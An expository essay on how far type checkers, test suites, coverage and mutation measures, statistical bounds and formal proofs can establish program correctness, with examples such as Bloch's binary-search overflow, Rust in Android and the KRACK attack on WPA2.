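The function is in TypeScript, Microsoft's typed extension of JavaScript. The first line declares `x` and `y` as numbers. The checker has a rule that adding two numbers gives a number, so it infers from `x + y` that the function returns a number.

Suppose another line of the program calls `addNumbers(3, "0")`, where the quotation marks make "0" a piece of text. The rule for calls requires each argument to have the declared type. The "0" does not, so the checker reports an error before the program runs. It accepts `addNumbers(3, 0)`. Plain JavaScript has no declared types and accepts both calls. In the first call, it converts the 3 to text, joins it to the "0" and prints 30.

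If the programmer had typed `x - y` by mistake, the checker would accept the function, because subtracting one number from another also gives a number and the checker's rules don't depend on the name `addNumbers`.

### What "cannot go wrong" means

Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", and he defined going wrong narrowly. A program in his small language goes wrong only if it uses something other than true or false as the condition of an "if", or applies something that is not a function, such as the number 3, as though it were one. Milner represents both failures by a special value called "wrong", which has no type. He proved that if an expression has a type under his rules, its value has that type too, so the value cannot be "wrong".

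A program that never finishes does not go wrong in this sense. In Milner's theory, non-termination has every type, so a function with return type "number" may run forever without contradicting the theorem. Hoare's P{Q}R also holds if Q never finishes.

Most proofs of this kind now follow Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, who treat running a program as rewriting it step by step. For example, (2 + 3) + 4 becomes 5 + 4 and then 9. The 9 is a value, meaning a finished result. The textbook *Practical Foundations for Programming Languages* divides the guarantee into two theorems:

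- Preservation: if an expression has a type and takes a step, the new expression has the same type.
- Progress: an expression that has a type is either a value or can take another step.

An expression is stuck if it is not a value and no rule gives it a next step. The course text *Types* gives the example 5 + true. Progress means that a well-typed program is not stuck. Preservation means that the program is still well typed after each step, so progress continues to apply. The program therefore either reaches a value or runs forever.

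"Wrong" now means "stuck", and the designers of a language decide which expressions are stuck. If the language's rules give no result for 1 divided by 0, a sound type system has to reject that division. Most languages have a rule for it instead. In Java, dividing the integer 1 by 0 throws an exception, and in JavaScript the result is the special value Infinity. Both outcomes count as steps, so a well-typed program may divide by zero.

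### Why a sound checker rejects some good programs

An ideal checker would accept every program that never goes wrong and reject all the others. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules this out for general-purpose languages. The theorem is that no procedure can always finish and correctly decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

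No type checker can accept exactly the programs that never go wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish. If the expression 5 + true is added after a program P that never goes wrong, the longer program goes wrong exactly when P finishes. An ideal checker would therefore accept the longer program exactly when P runs forever, and so would decide whether P finishes, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program.

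A type checker therefore has to accept some programs that go wrong, fail to finish on some programs, or reject some that are fine. A sound checker that always finishes rejects some programs that are fine, so it is too strong.

Milner gives an example of a program that his type checker rejects even though nothing would go wrong when it ran. The program has a function that applies another function to both members of a pair, and uses it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words. The checker rejects this because its rules require both members of the pair to have the same type. The programmer can instead write a function that reverses the two lists directly, which the checker accepts. Milner was not sure how burdensome such restrictions would be. A more elaborate checker could accept his example, but by Rice's theorem it would still reject some other good program.

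### Four types for a bank transfer

A checker can exclude more mistakes if it has more precise types to check. Suppose a bank keeps a ledger of account balances. The function `transfer` takes the ledger, the account to pay from, the account to pay into and the amount, and returns the new ledger. To move 50 from account 1001 to account 1002, a programmer writes `transfer(ledger, 1001, 1002, 50)`. The types of this function can become stricter in four steps.

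1. Accounts and amounts are plain integers. The checker rejects a call that gives the amount as the text "50". It accepts `transfer(ledger, 50, 1001, 1002)`, where the programmer has put the amount too early and the function tries to move 1,002 from account 50.
2. Accounts and amounts have separate types. Both still contain whole numbers, but the checker does not let one stand in for the other, so it rejects the jumbled call. It accepts an amount of −50, which takes money from the person who should receive it.
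3. Amounts cannot be negative. A customer may type in the amount while the program is running, so a common technique is to let only one function create amounts and have it refuse negative numbers. The type checker makes sure that no other code bypasses that function. But `transfer` itself may still create money. Suppose it looks up both balances, then stores the reduced one, then stores the increased one. If someone moves 50 from an account containing 100 to the same account, the function stores 50 and then 150.
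4. The function's return type is "a ledger with the same total as the one received". This is a dependent type, meaning a type that can refer to particular values, here the ledger in the call. The programmer has to supply a proof that the total stays the same in every case. No such proof exists while a transfer from an account to itself adds 50, so the checker rejects the code until someone fixes it. It accepts a function that returns the ledger unchanged and never moves any money.

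A type that guarantees only that a transfer conserves money still allows many wrong results. Suppose a ledger has two accounts containing 100 and 20, and balances are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero. There are 121 ways to divide the total of 120, and only one of them, 50 and 70, is the correct result of moving 50 from the first account to the second. A stricter type could require the correct balance for every account. Proving that the function has this type would establish everything it is supposed to do to the ledger, but would not establish whether the customer had authorised the payment. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean support such types, but most widely used languages do not.

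### Deliberate holes

Because sound checkers reject some useful programs, many languages give programmers ways around the rules. Microsoft went further by choosing an unsound type system for TypeScript, which makes the language easier to use with existing JavaScript code. If a list contains three numbers and a program reads the tenth, TypeScript by default gives the result the type "number", even though the result is actually "undefined", JavaScript's marker for a missing value.

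Programmers can also give a value the type `any`, which turns off most checks on it, or use a cast, which asserts that a value has a particular type. For example, a programmer can use a cast to declare that data from a server describe a bank account. TypeScript removes the types before the program runs, so if the server sends something else, the program continues with the wrong kind of data. Java checks many casts while the program runs and stops with an error if the value has the wrong type. This preserves soundness, but the error may not appear until a user runs the program.

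Rust is a language for operating systems and other low-level software. Its checker is designed to ensure memory safety, which means, among other things, that a program never uses memory outside the area it has reserved or after releasing it. Attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a device. Rust confines the main exceptions to this guarantee to blocks marked `unsafe`. Programmers need these blocks because an operating system has to communicate directly with hardware and call code in other languages, and the checker cannot verify those operations. Most of the usual checks still apply inside the blocks, but Rust's guarantee depends on the programmer using the extra operations correctly.

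About 4% of the Rust code in Android is in unsafe blocks (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). In 2025, Google's engineers found that unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, could write past the end of a reserved area of memory. They fixed the error before any public release. Android's memory allocator surrounds some areas with pages that a program cannot write to, so the error caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data.

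This is the only potential memory-safety vulnerability that Google reports in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for its C and C++ code is close to 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even if this much Rust code contained five or six on average, the rate would be only about one per million. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and engineers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of component. These differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

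Memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to Google figures cited by The Hacker News (2025), so the low share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common.

### How many bugs types catch

Gao and colleagues studied how many ordinary bugs a type checker would have caught. They randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added types around the part that the fix had changed, and ran two checkers, TypeScript 2.0 and Facebook's Flow 0.30. They counted a bug as detectable if a checker reported an error there and the added types were consistent with the correct program. Without the second condition, someone could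 "detect" any bug by adding a false type.

Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. They caught mostly the same bugs, 63 in total. Of the bugs that both missed, 78% were errors in implementing what the program was supposed to do, such as an incomplete condition. The next largest group involved the contents of strings, such as a misspelled web address, which has the same type as a correct one.

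The 15% figure depends on the checker's rules. TypeScript 2.0 had just introduced an option that reports an error when a value might be missing and the code doesn't allow for that. The researchers found that the previous version could not detect 22 of the 60 bugs TypeScript caught, so it would have caught 38, or 9.5%.

Gao and colleagues consider 15% an underestimate of what types can do, because they studied only bugs that had reached a shared repository, and types also catch mistakes that programmers correct before sharing their code. On the other hand, the researchers already knew where each bug was and how the developers had fixed it. They argue that developers who used types throughout a project would already have most of the annotations and would only need to add types to a small change. But such developers might still choose a looser type, or `any`, where a precise one would have exposed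 the bug.

### Do typed languages have fewer bugs overall?

A type checker's guarantees don't establish whether projects in typed languages end up with fewer bugs. In a 2014 study of 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages, Baishakhi Ray and colleagues counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They adjusted for each project's age, size, number of changes and number of developers. Eleven languages had more or fewer bug fixes than average, and the differences were statistically significant but small.

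The results were mixed for static types, which a checker verifies before the program runs. Many readers still took the results as evidence for static types. TypeScript, Haskell and Scala had fewer bug fixes, but so did Ruby and Clojure, which do not have static types. C and C++, which do have them, were among the languages with more bug fixes.

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data. They removed errors, corrected for testing many languages at once, and asked independent developers to check a sample of the supposed bug fixes. They estimated that 36% of these were not bug fixes. After the corrections, only four languages still differed significantly from the average, and the differences were extremely small.

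Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that they had claimed only a weak association and had warned that it might have other causes, such as the personalities of people who prefer certain languages. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the original wording was careful, but they found that 26 papers citing the results described them as effects of the language and only four as associations. The two groups disagree about how much of the association survives, but neither claims these data show that types reduce the number of bugs.

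The data also don't show that types make no difference. If a third of the labels are wrong, the errors can hide a moderate effect. Many of the bugs are also of kinds that types rarely prevent. In the 2014 study, a language that prevented every memory error would have eliminated only 5% of the bugs, though Berger and colleagues could not repeat that part of the analysis. Memory safety matters much more in Google's figures because they count security vulnerabilities, among which memory errors have been far more common.

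Google also has some evidence about code quality more generally. Vander Stoep reports that Android engineers roll back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar-sized changes in C++. Many of the same people write both, so differences in personality are a less likely explanation. But nobody assigned the work to the two languages at random, and Google is assessing its own decision to adopt Rust.

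### Enforcing types while a language model writes

A type checker can also guide a language model while it writes code. An ordinary checker needs a complete program, but a model writes code in small pieces called tokens. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for part of TypeScript that works on unfinished code. Each time the model proposes a token, the checker looks for a continuation that would produce a well-typed program. If it finds none, it discards the token and the model proposes another. In one case, the checker stopped a model from passing a number to a function that requires text, and the model then added code to convert the number to text.

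The researchers tested six openly available models on short programming tasks. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, the method removed 75% of the compilation errors on one set of tasks and 56% on the other. The number of programs that passed the tests rose by only 3.5% on average. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and most of the models' programs had compiled without the method.

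Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same six models and found that it usually made the results worse. In one set of tasks, Qwen2.5 32B passed the tests on 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it. The checker does not support several features of TypeScript, such as calling a function defined later in the code. When the checker rejects valid code that a model is about to write, the model has to continue in a way it would rarely choose, and it sometimes produces text until it runs out of time or tokens.

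The two studies differ because Mündler and colleagues applied the checker only to tasks where the model's first attempt had failed to compile, to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. Their figures therefore suggest what a more complete checker might achieve. Biagiola and colleagues measured what happens when the existing checker controls everything a model writes. That checker is too strict mainly because it lacks features that engineers could add, not because of the limit set by Rice's theorem.

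Biagiola and colleagues also tested a syntax-only checker that accepted every valid program. It improved results by up to 54% for a model with 2 billion parameters, but by only 2.5% for one with 32 billion, so larger models may have less to gain. The benefit may last longer for languages that are rare in training data. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models from 2024 and early 2025 in which 40% to 60% of OCaml and Haskell programs failed to compile.

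## Test suites: choosing inputs and judging outputs

A type checker accepts `x - y` in a function that should add two numbers, but a single test exposes the mistake, since running the function on 3 and 4 gives −1 instead of 7. A test can catch errors that a type checker misses because it runs the code and checks the result.

The course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two whole numbers:

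```
public int min(int a, int b) {
  if (a < b)
    return a;
  return b;
}
```

The test in the notes calls `min(1, 2)` and checks that the result is 1. The input is the pair 1 and 2, and the run is one execution of the function. The oracle is the expected answer and the rule that the result must equal it. The verdict is "pass" or "fail". Any of these four parts can let a wrong program pass.

A Java `int` has 2³² possible values, so a function that takes two of them has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and each test covers only one. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

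A test's result can depend on more than its input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues also list configuration settings, database contents and the state of devices as things that can affect a program, so the same test can pass today and fail tomorrow. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, had to remove automatically generated tests that failed only sometimes, for example because they used the time of day. They treated a suite as stable once it had passed five times in a row, but a suite that fails in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

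The oracle may check too little. Most tests compare only the returned value and don't measure the run's time, memory or power use. LLVM's slow sort would have passed any such test without a time limit.

The verdict can therefore be wrong in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss and the false alarm. In a miss, the test passes although the program did something wrong, because the oracle is too weak. In a false alarm, the test fails although the program behaved properly, because the oracle is too strong.

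### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the problem of determining the correct output for a test input. This is easy for `min(1, 2)`, but for many programs it is the hardest part of testing. Barr and colleagues point out that people have worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades. Even if a tool generates a million inputs, someone still has to decide what the program should do with each one.

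Two of Smith's examples show how much the difficulty of checking an output varies. One multiplication is enough to check a proposed pair of factors. In the milk round, a tester can easily check that a route visits every store, but to check that no shorter route exists, the tester would generally have to solve the problem the program is meant to solve.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In the largest group, with 317 publications, it comes from a specification. For example, a tester can check a sort's output on any list against the specification "in order, with the same items" without first writing down the sorted list. But most testers in industry have no formal specification.

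Another 245 publications derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Google's saved copies of old output were oracles of this kind. They raised false alarms when the new sorting algorithm ordered ties differently. They can also produce misses, because if the old output was wrong, the test passes only while the program repeats the error.

Metamorphic testing relies on the fact that a tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how two outputs should be related. For example, listing the same stores in a different order should not change the length of the shortest milk round. A program that visits the stores in the order listed would usually fail this test, but one that always drives from north to south would pass, even though its route is rarely the shortest.

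A further 76 publications rely on implicit oracles, which check for behaviour that is almost always wrong, such as a crash. Testers can use them without knowing what the program is for, but they miss any wrong answer the program returns without crashing. Just and colleagues ran test-generation tools on programs with known faults. JCrasher, which tries to make a program crash, averaged about 48,000 tests per suite, and 0.6% of its suites exposed the fault. EvoSuite, which records what the program returns and treats that as the right answer, averaged 68 tests per suite, and 22.3% of its suites exposed the fault. The tools also choose inputs differently, so the difference in oracles may not explain the whole gap.

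The researchers generated EvoSuite's tests from the repaired version of each program and then ran them on the faulty one, so the recorded outputs already reflected the repair. Developers don't have a repaired version to start from, and if they ran the tool on the faulty program, it would record the faulty outputs as correct.

The remaining 56 publications deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person has to judge the output. People can draw on expectations that nobody has written down, but they are slow and expensive, and few will check a million results carefully.

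### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a general property serves as the oracle and a small program called a generator produces the inputs. As LaFontaine, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe it in *We've Got You Covered*, the programmer supplies a precondition, a postcondition and a generator. The testing framework draws a random input, discards it if it breaks the precondition, and otherwise runs the function and checks the postcondition.

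Many frameworks can build a simple generator from the input's type, but its random values often break the precondition. For example, if a function expects a binary search tree (a branching structure that arranges items by their order) with at least three items, about 95% of the trees from a simple generator would be useless. Programmers then write their own generators, which can leave out valid inputs.

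One generator in the paper should produce lists of even numbers with one to n + 1 items. It lacks the line that would let it stop early, so it always produces exactly n + 1 items. If n is 4, every list has five items, and a function that fails only on lists with one item will pass every test, no matter how many are run. Frameworks report how many inputs they discarded for breaking the precondition, but not which valid inputs the generator can never produce.

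LaFontaine and colleagues address this with coverage types. An ordinary type requires every value a generator returns to fit the type, whereas a coverage type requires the generator to be able to return every value that fits. A generator that returns only the lists [0] and [2] satisfies the ordinary type "a list of one number from 0 to 2" but not the corresponding coverage type, because it never returns [1]. The researchers' tool, Cobb, uses coverage types to find which values a generator misses and writes code to produce them.

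An input that a generator can produce may still be very unlikely. If a generator picks two 32-bit numbers independently and uniformly, they are equal about once in 4.3 billion draws, so a million tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of including an equal pair. A programmer can make the generator produce equal pairs more often, but has reason to do so only if they already suspect that equal numbers cause trouble.

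### The binary-search bug

A fault that Joshua Bloch described in 2006 had survived for years because nobody had tried a large enough input. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* (1986) contains a binary search that Bentley proved correct and then tested. According to Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, it contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The core of his version is as follows:

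```
int low = 0;
int high = a.length - 1;
while (low <= high) {
  int mid = (low + high) / 2;
  int midVal = a[mid];
  if (midVal < key)
    low = mid + 1;
  else if (midVal > key)
    high = mid - 1;
  else
    return mid;
}
```

The variables `low` and `high` mark the part of the ordered array `a` that may still contain the number `key`, and each pass halves that part.

The bug is in the line that computes `mid`. The largest value of a Java `int` is 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. This happens, for example, in a search for a number in the last position of an array of 1.5 billion items.

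1. At first `low` is 0 and `high` is 1,499,999,999, so `mid` is 749,999,999. The item there is too small, and `low` becomes 750,000,000.
2. The sum of `low` and `high` is now 2,249,999,999, which is too large for an `int`. It wraps round to −2,044,967,297, and half of that is −1,022,483,648.
3. No array has a position with a negative number, so Java stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable.

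The sum can become too large only when the array has more than about a billion (2³⁰) items. At four bytes each, these take up more than four gigabytes. Bloch says such arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

Bentley argued that the line sets `mid` to the average of `low` and `high`, rounded down, but this assumes integers of unlimited size. Type checking missed the bug because the sum of two `int` values is still an `int`, even when it overflows. In Java, the overflow makes the program stop with an error, so even the crudest oracle would have caught the bug if the tests had included a large enough input.

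Bloch's repair is to compute `low + ((high - low) / 2)`. In the example, this gives 750,000,000 + 374,999,999, or 1,124,999,999, and no step exceeds the limit. His original repair for C and C++ was also defective. In 2008 he added a note explaining that a reader had found the problem, which was that the code relied on behaviour the C standard leaves undefined.

Bloch concludes that a proof is not enough and that programmers must also test. But testing had also failed to catch the bug, and a proof that took the 32-bit limit into account would have exposed it. A tester could also have found it by running the program with 8-bit numbers, which go up to 127, because the same error would then appear in an array of 65 items.

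### Coverage

No suite can try every input, so developers want to measure how thorough their tests are. The most common measure is coverage. Statement coverage, often called line coverage, is the share of the program's executable statements that the tests run. The test `min(1, 2)` runs the comparison and `return a`, which are two of the three statements. Adding `min(2, 1)` brings coverage to 100%.

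A test cannot find a fault in code that it never runs, so low coverage reveals a gap. High coverage is much less informative. A few searches in an array of ten items would run every statement of the binary search, including the one with the bug, without triggering it. Statement coverage also doesn't depend on the oracle, so deleting every check from a test suite but keeping the calls would leave its coverage unchanged.

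Stricter measures include decision coverage, which counts the branches that the tests take, such as both outcomes of an "if". Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, also measured modified condition coverage, which requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions. Aviation authorities require a similar measure for an aircraft's most critical software. Tests of the binary search could reach 100% on all of these measures using only small arrays, because no decision in the code checks for the size at which the sum becomes too large.

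### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The first three mutants of `min` below come from *Lecture 2*, and the last is a further example.

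| Version of `min` | Result for 1, 2 | Result for 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | 2 | 2 |
| Always returns `b` | 2 | 1 |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | 1 | 1 |
| Always returns `a` | 1 | 2 |

The test `min(1, 2)` kills the first two mutants but not the one that always returns `a`. The programmer therefore has a reason to add `min(2, 1)`, which kills that mutant too.

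No test can kill the mutant with `<=`, because its comparison differs from the original's only when the two numbers are equal, and then both versions return the same value. Programmers call such a mutant equivalent. Deciding whether an arbitrary mutant is equivalent is undecidable, so someone has to inspect the survivors or guess. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. This removed 35% of the mutants in one of the programs they studied, though the tests may have been too weak to kill some of them.

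### How well the two measures predict fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the tests of five large Java programs. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, coverage correlated strongly with how well suites killed mutants, at 0.81 to 0.95 for statement coverage (1 would mean that both measures ranked the suites identically). But larger suites cover more code and kill more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was generally low to moderate. For Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter forms of coverage predicted no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that developers should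 use coverage to find untested code, not as a target.

Their study counted mutants, so its relevance depends on whether mutants resemble real faults. Just and colleagues examined this using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. When developers find a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. The researchers compared suites with and without these improvements, 480 pairs in all. The improved suite killed more mutants in 75% of the pairs but covered more statements in only 46%. In the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, the improved suite killed more mutants in 59%, so a mutation score can reflect improvements that coverage does not.

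For 27% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutant. The researchers thought better tools could generate suitable mutants for about a third of these. One such fault was in code that computed `-dim / 2` with integer division, which is correct for even values of `dim` but gives −1 instead of −1.5 when `dim` is 3. For the other two thirds, about 17% of all the faults, the researchers saw no obvious small change that would have helped.

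Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, object to studies that compare random suites of the same size. Developers usually write a test because it exercises something new, rather than choosing one at random, so coverage, size and fault detection rise together. Because coverage and size are so closely linked, holding size fixed weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. The drop in correlation that Inozemtseva and Holmes found therefore doesn't show that coverage is a poor guide to which test to write next.

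Chen and colleagues tested that use directly on 231 of the real faults. They built up suites from the developers' existing tests, adding a test only if it raised coverage, and did the same with mutants. Suites built by either method found the fault more often than random suites of the same size. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until the suite had covered everything the existing tests could cover. Selecting for coverage first and then switching to mutants was the most effective method. Chen and colleagues say that Google uses a similar arrangement, chosen for practical reasons.

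Neither measure can detect code that is missing from the program. In the web service that let any user delete another user's data, nobody had written the line that checks for an administrator. A tool cannot report a missing line as uncovered or mutate it, so a test suite could score perfectly on both measures without ever trying the deletion as an ordinary user.

### How many failures a clean run allows

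Coverage and mutation scores compare test suites, but they don't give the chance that the program will fail in use. Statistics can put a limit on that chance under strong assumptions: the tester draws inputs at random in the same proportions as real use, each test is independent of the others, and the oracle is always right.

If the program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

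After 1,000 passes, the bound is 3 in 1,000, so the program could still fail 3,000 times in a million calls. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The bound means only that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A program that fails once in 1,000 calls has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is at most one in a billion flight hours. To show at the 95% level that a system meets this target, testers would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 342 years. If one failure occurred, the total required would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. If engineers then repaired the fault, the earlier hours would count as evidence for the repaired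 program only if the engineers could argue that the repair had changed nothing else. Testing alone therefore cannot establish a rate this low before the system goes into service.

A different statistic is useful in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and usually checks for crashes. Fuzzers can also record which behaviours each run triggers, such as the path it takes through the code. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 50 behaviours have appeared once each in a million runs, the estimate is 1 in 20,000.

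If each run shows one behaviour, a run that came last would have shown something new only if no other run had shown the same behaviour. This is true of 50 of the million runs, so a last run chosen at random would have had a 50 in a million chance of showing something new.

This figure estimates the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour. If no run has failed so far, and a failure would count as a new behaviour, the chance that the next run fails can be no higher. It is usually lower, because most new behaviours are harmless. The estimate assumes that all inputs come from the same source. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code.

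### When the bounds do not apply

These figures apply only to inputs like those in the tests. If the binary search had passed a million searches in small arrays, the bound on its failure rate for such searches would have been 3 in a million. In an array of 1.5 billion items, it fails on every number in the upper half, so its failure rate is about 50%. The bound for small arrays remains correct but doesn't apply to large ones. A company's data can gradually grow from one size to the other without any change to the code.

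When attackers can choose the inputs, the failure rate is almost irrelevant, and what matters is whether any harmful input exists and how hard it is to find. If a function of two 32-bit numbers fails on only one pair, random testing will practically never find that pair, and ordinary users will probably never encounter it. But an attacker who finds it by reading the code can use it every time. The person who reported LLVM's slow sort similarly wrote a program to construct the lists that triggered the problem.

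A weak oracle also loosens the bound. Suppose it detects each failure with probability one in ten. A thousand passes then limit the rate of detected failures to 3 in 1,000, but the true failure rate could be ten times higher, at 30 in 1,000. If the oracle never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of passes limits how often that kind occurs.

The calculation also requires that nobody used the test results to choose the program. If someone tries many programs and keeps one because it passes, or a language model revises its code until the tests pass, those passes no longer support the 3/n bound. The tester then needs inputs that were not used to write or choose the program.

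## Formal specifications and proofs

A test suite samples a program's inputs, while a proof can cover all of them at once. Hoare's program for division, which never finishes if asked to divide by zero, makes a good small example once a precondition excludes zero:

```
function divide(x, y):
  q = 0
  r = x
  while r >= y:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
  return q, r
```

The precondition is that x and y are whole numbers, with x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is that x = q × y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder. To divide 17 by 5, the function subtracts 5 three times and returns q = 3 and r = 2.

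The loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow each pass separately. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. The invariant for this loop is that x = q × y + r and r ≥ 0. When dividing 17 by 5, the values of (q, r) are (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), and each pair satisfies 17 = 5q + r. The general proof has four steps.

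1. At the start, q is 0 and r is x. Since 0 × y + x = x, and the precondition gives x ≥ 0, the invariant is true.
2. A pass begins only if r ≥ y, so r − y is not negative. The new values are q + 1 and r − y, and (q + 1) × y + (r − y) = q × y + r, which is still x.
3. The loop stops only when r < y. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
4. Since y is at least 1, each pass lowers r by at least 1, and r never falls below 0. The loop therefore stops after at most x passes.

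The first three steps establish what Hoare wrote as P{Q}R, and the fourth shows that the program terminates. The proof also works for 32-bit integers, unlike Bentley's proof of binary search, because neither q nor r ever exceeds x.

The difficult part is usually finding the invariant. The condition "r ≥ 0" also holds after every pass through the loop, but it is not enough on its own to derive the postcondition. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes how the Dafny language leaves much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, although programmers often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints. In CompCert, a C compiler verified in the proof assistant Rocq, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

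Language models are reducing the work needed to write proofs. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), zoep estimates that verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years. The same author had a coding agent write a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a compiler in about four days, after a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. However quickly a proof is written, it still establishes only its stated theorem, for the code it covers and under its assumptions.

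### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A formally verified system can still fail in three places: in properties nobody stated, in parts of the system nobody verified, and in the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to work. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found bugs in all three places, as they report in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

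| Where the bugs lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Shim, the unverified code that connects the verified core to the network and disks | 11 | In Verdi, a crash while the system was saving a snapshot could lose data |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

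The researchers found no bugs in the protocols the developers had proved correct. The shim belongs in two of the three places, because nobody had verified it and the proofs also assumed that it matched their model of the network and disks. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers studied only three systems and were looking for broken assumptions.

### Properties nobody stated

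In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which describes the KRACK attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. A device joining such a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. It installs the key after the third message and replies with the fourth. It then encrypts each packet using the key and a counter, and it must never use the same counter value twice with one key.

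If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third. A device that followed the standard would then reinstall the same key, which reset the counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

To encrypt a packet, the device derives a stream of bits K from the key and the counter, then combines K with the packet by "exclusive or" (⊕), an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. If packets P and Q are both encrypted with K, the attacker can capture P ⊕ K and Q ⊕ K and combine them to get P ⊕ Q. An attacker who can guess P can then work out Q.

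Researchers proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Vanhoef and Piessens point out that both properties still hold during the attack. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it could not establish that the device installs it only once. Windows and iOS escaped the main form of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated third message. In 2020, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof about the patched protocol, using a model that includes key installation and the counters.

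A property like "install each key once" is easy to state after an attack. An Anthropic experiment on logic bugs gives some idea of how much it helps to have the right property beforehand. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old source code containing 21 known bugs. When the model attempted informal correctness proofs and had to infer the rules from the code, it found 8. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found all 21. An agent that simply reviewed the code found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

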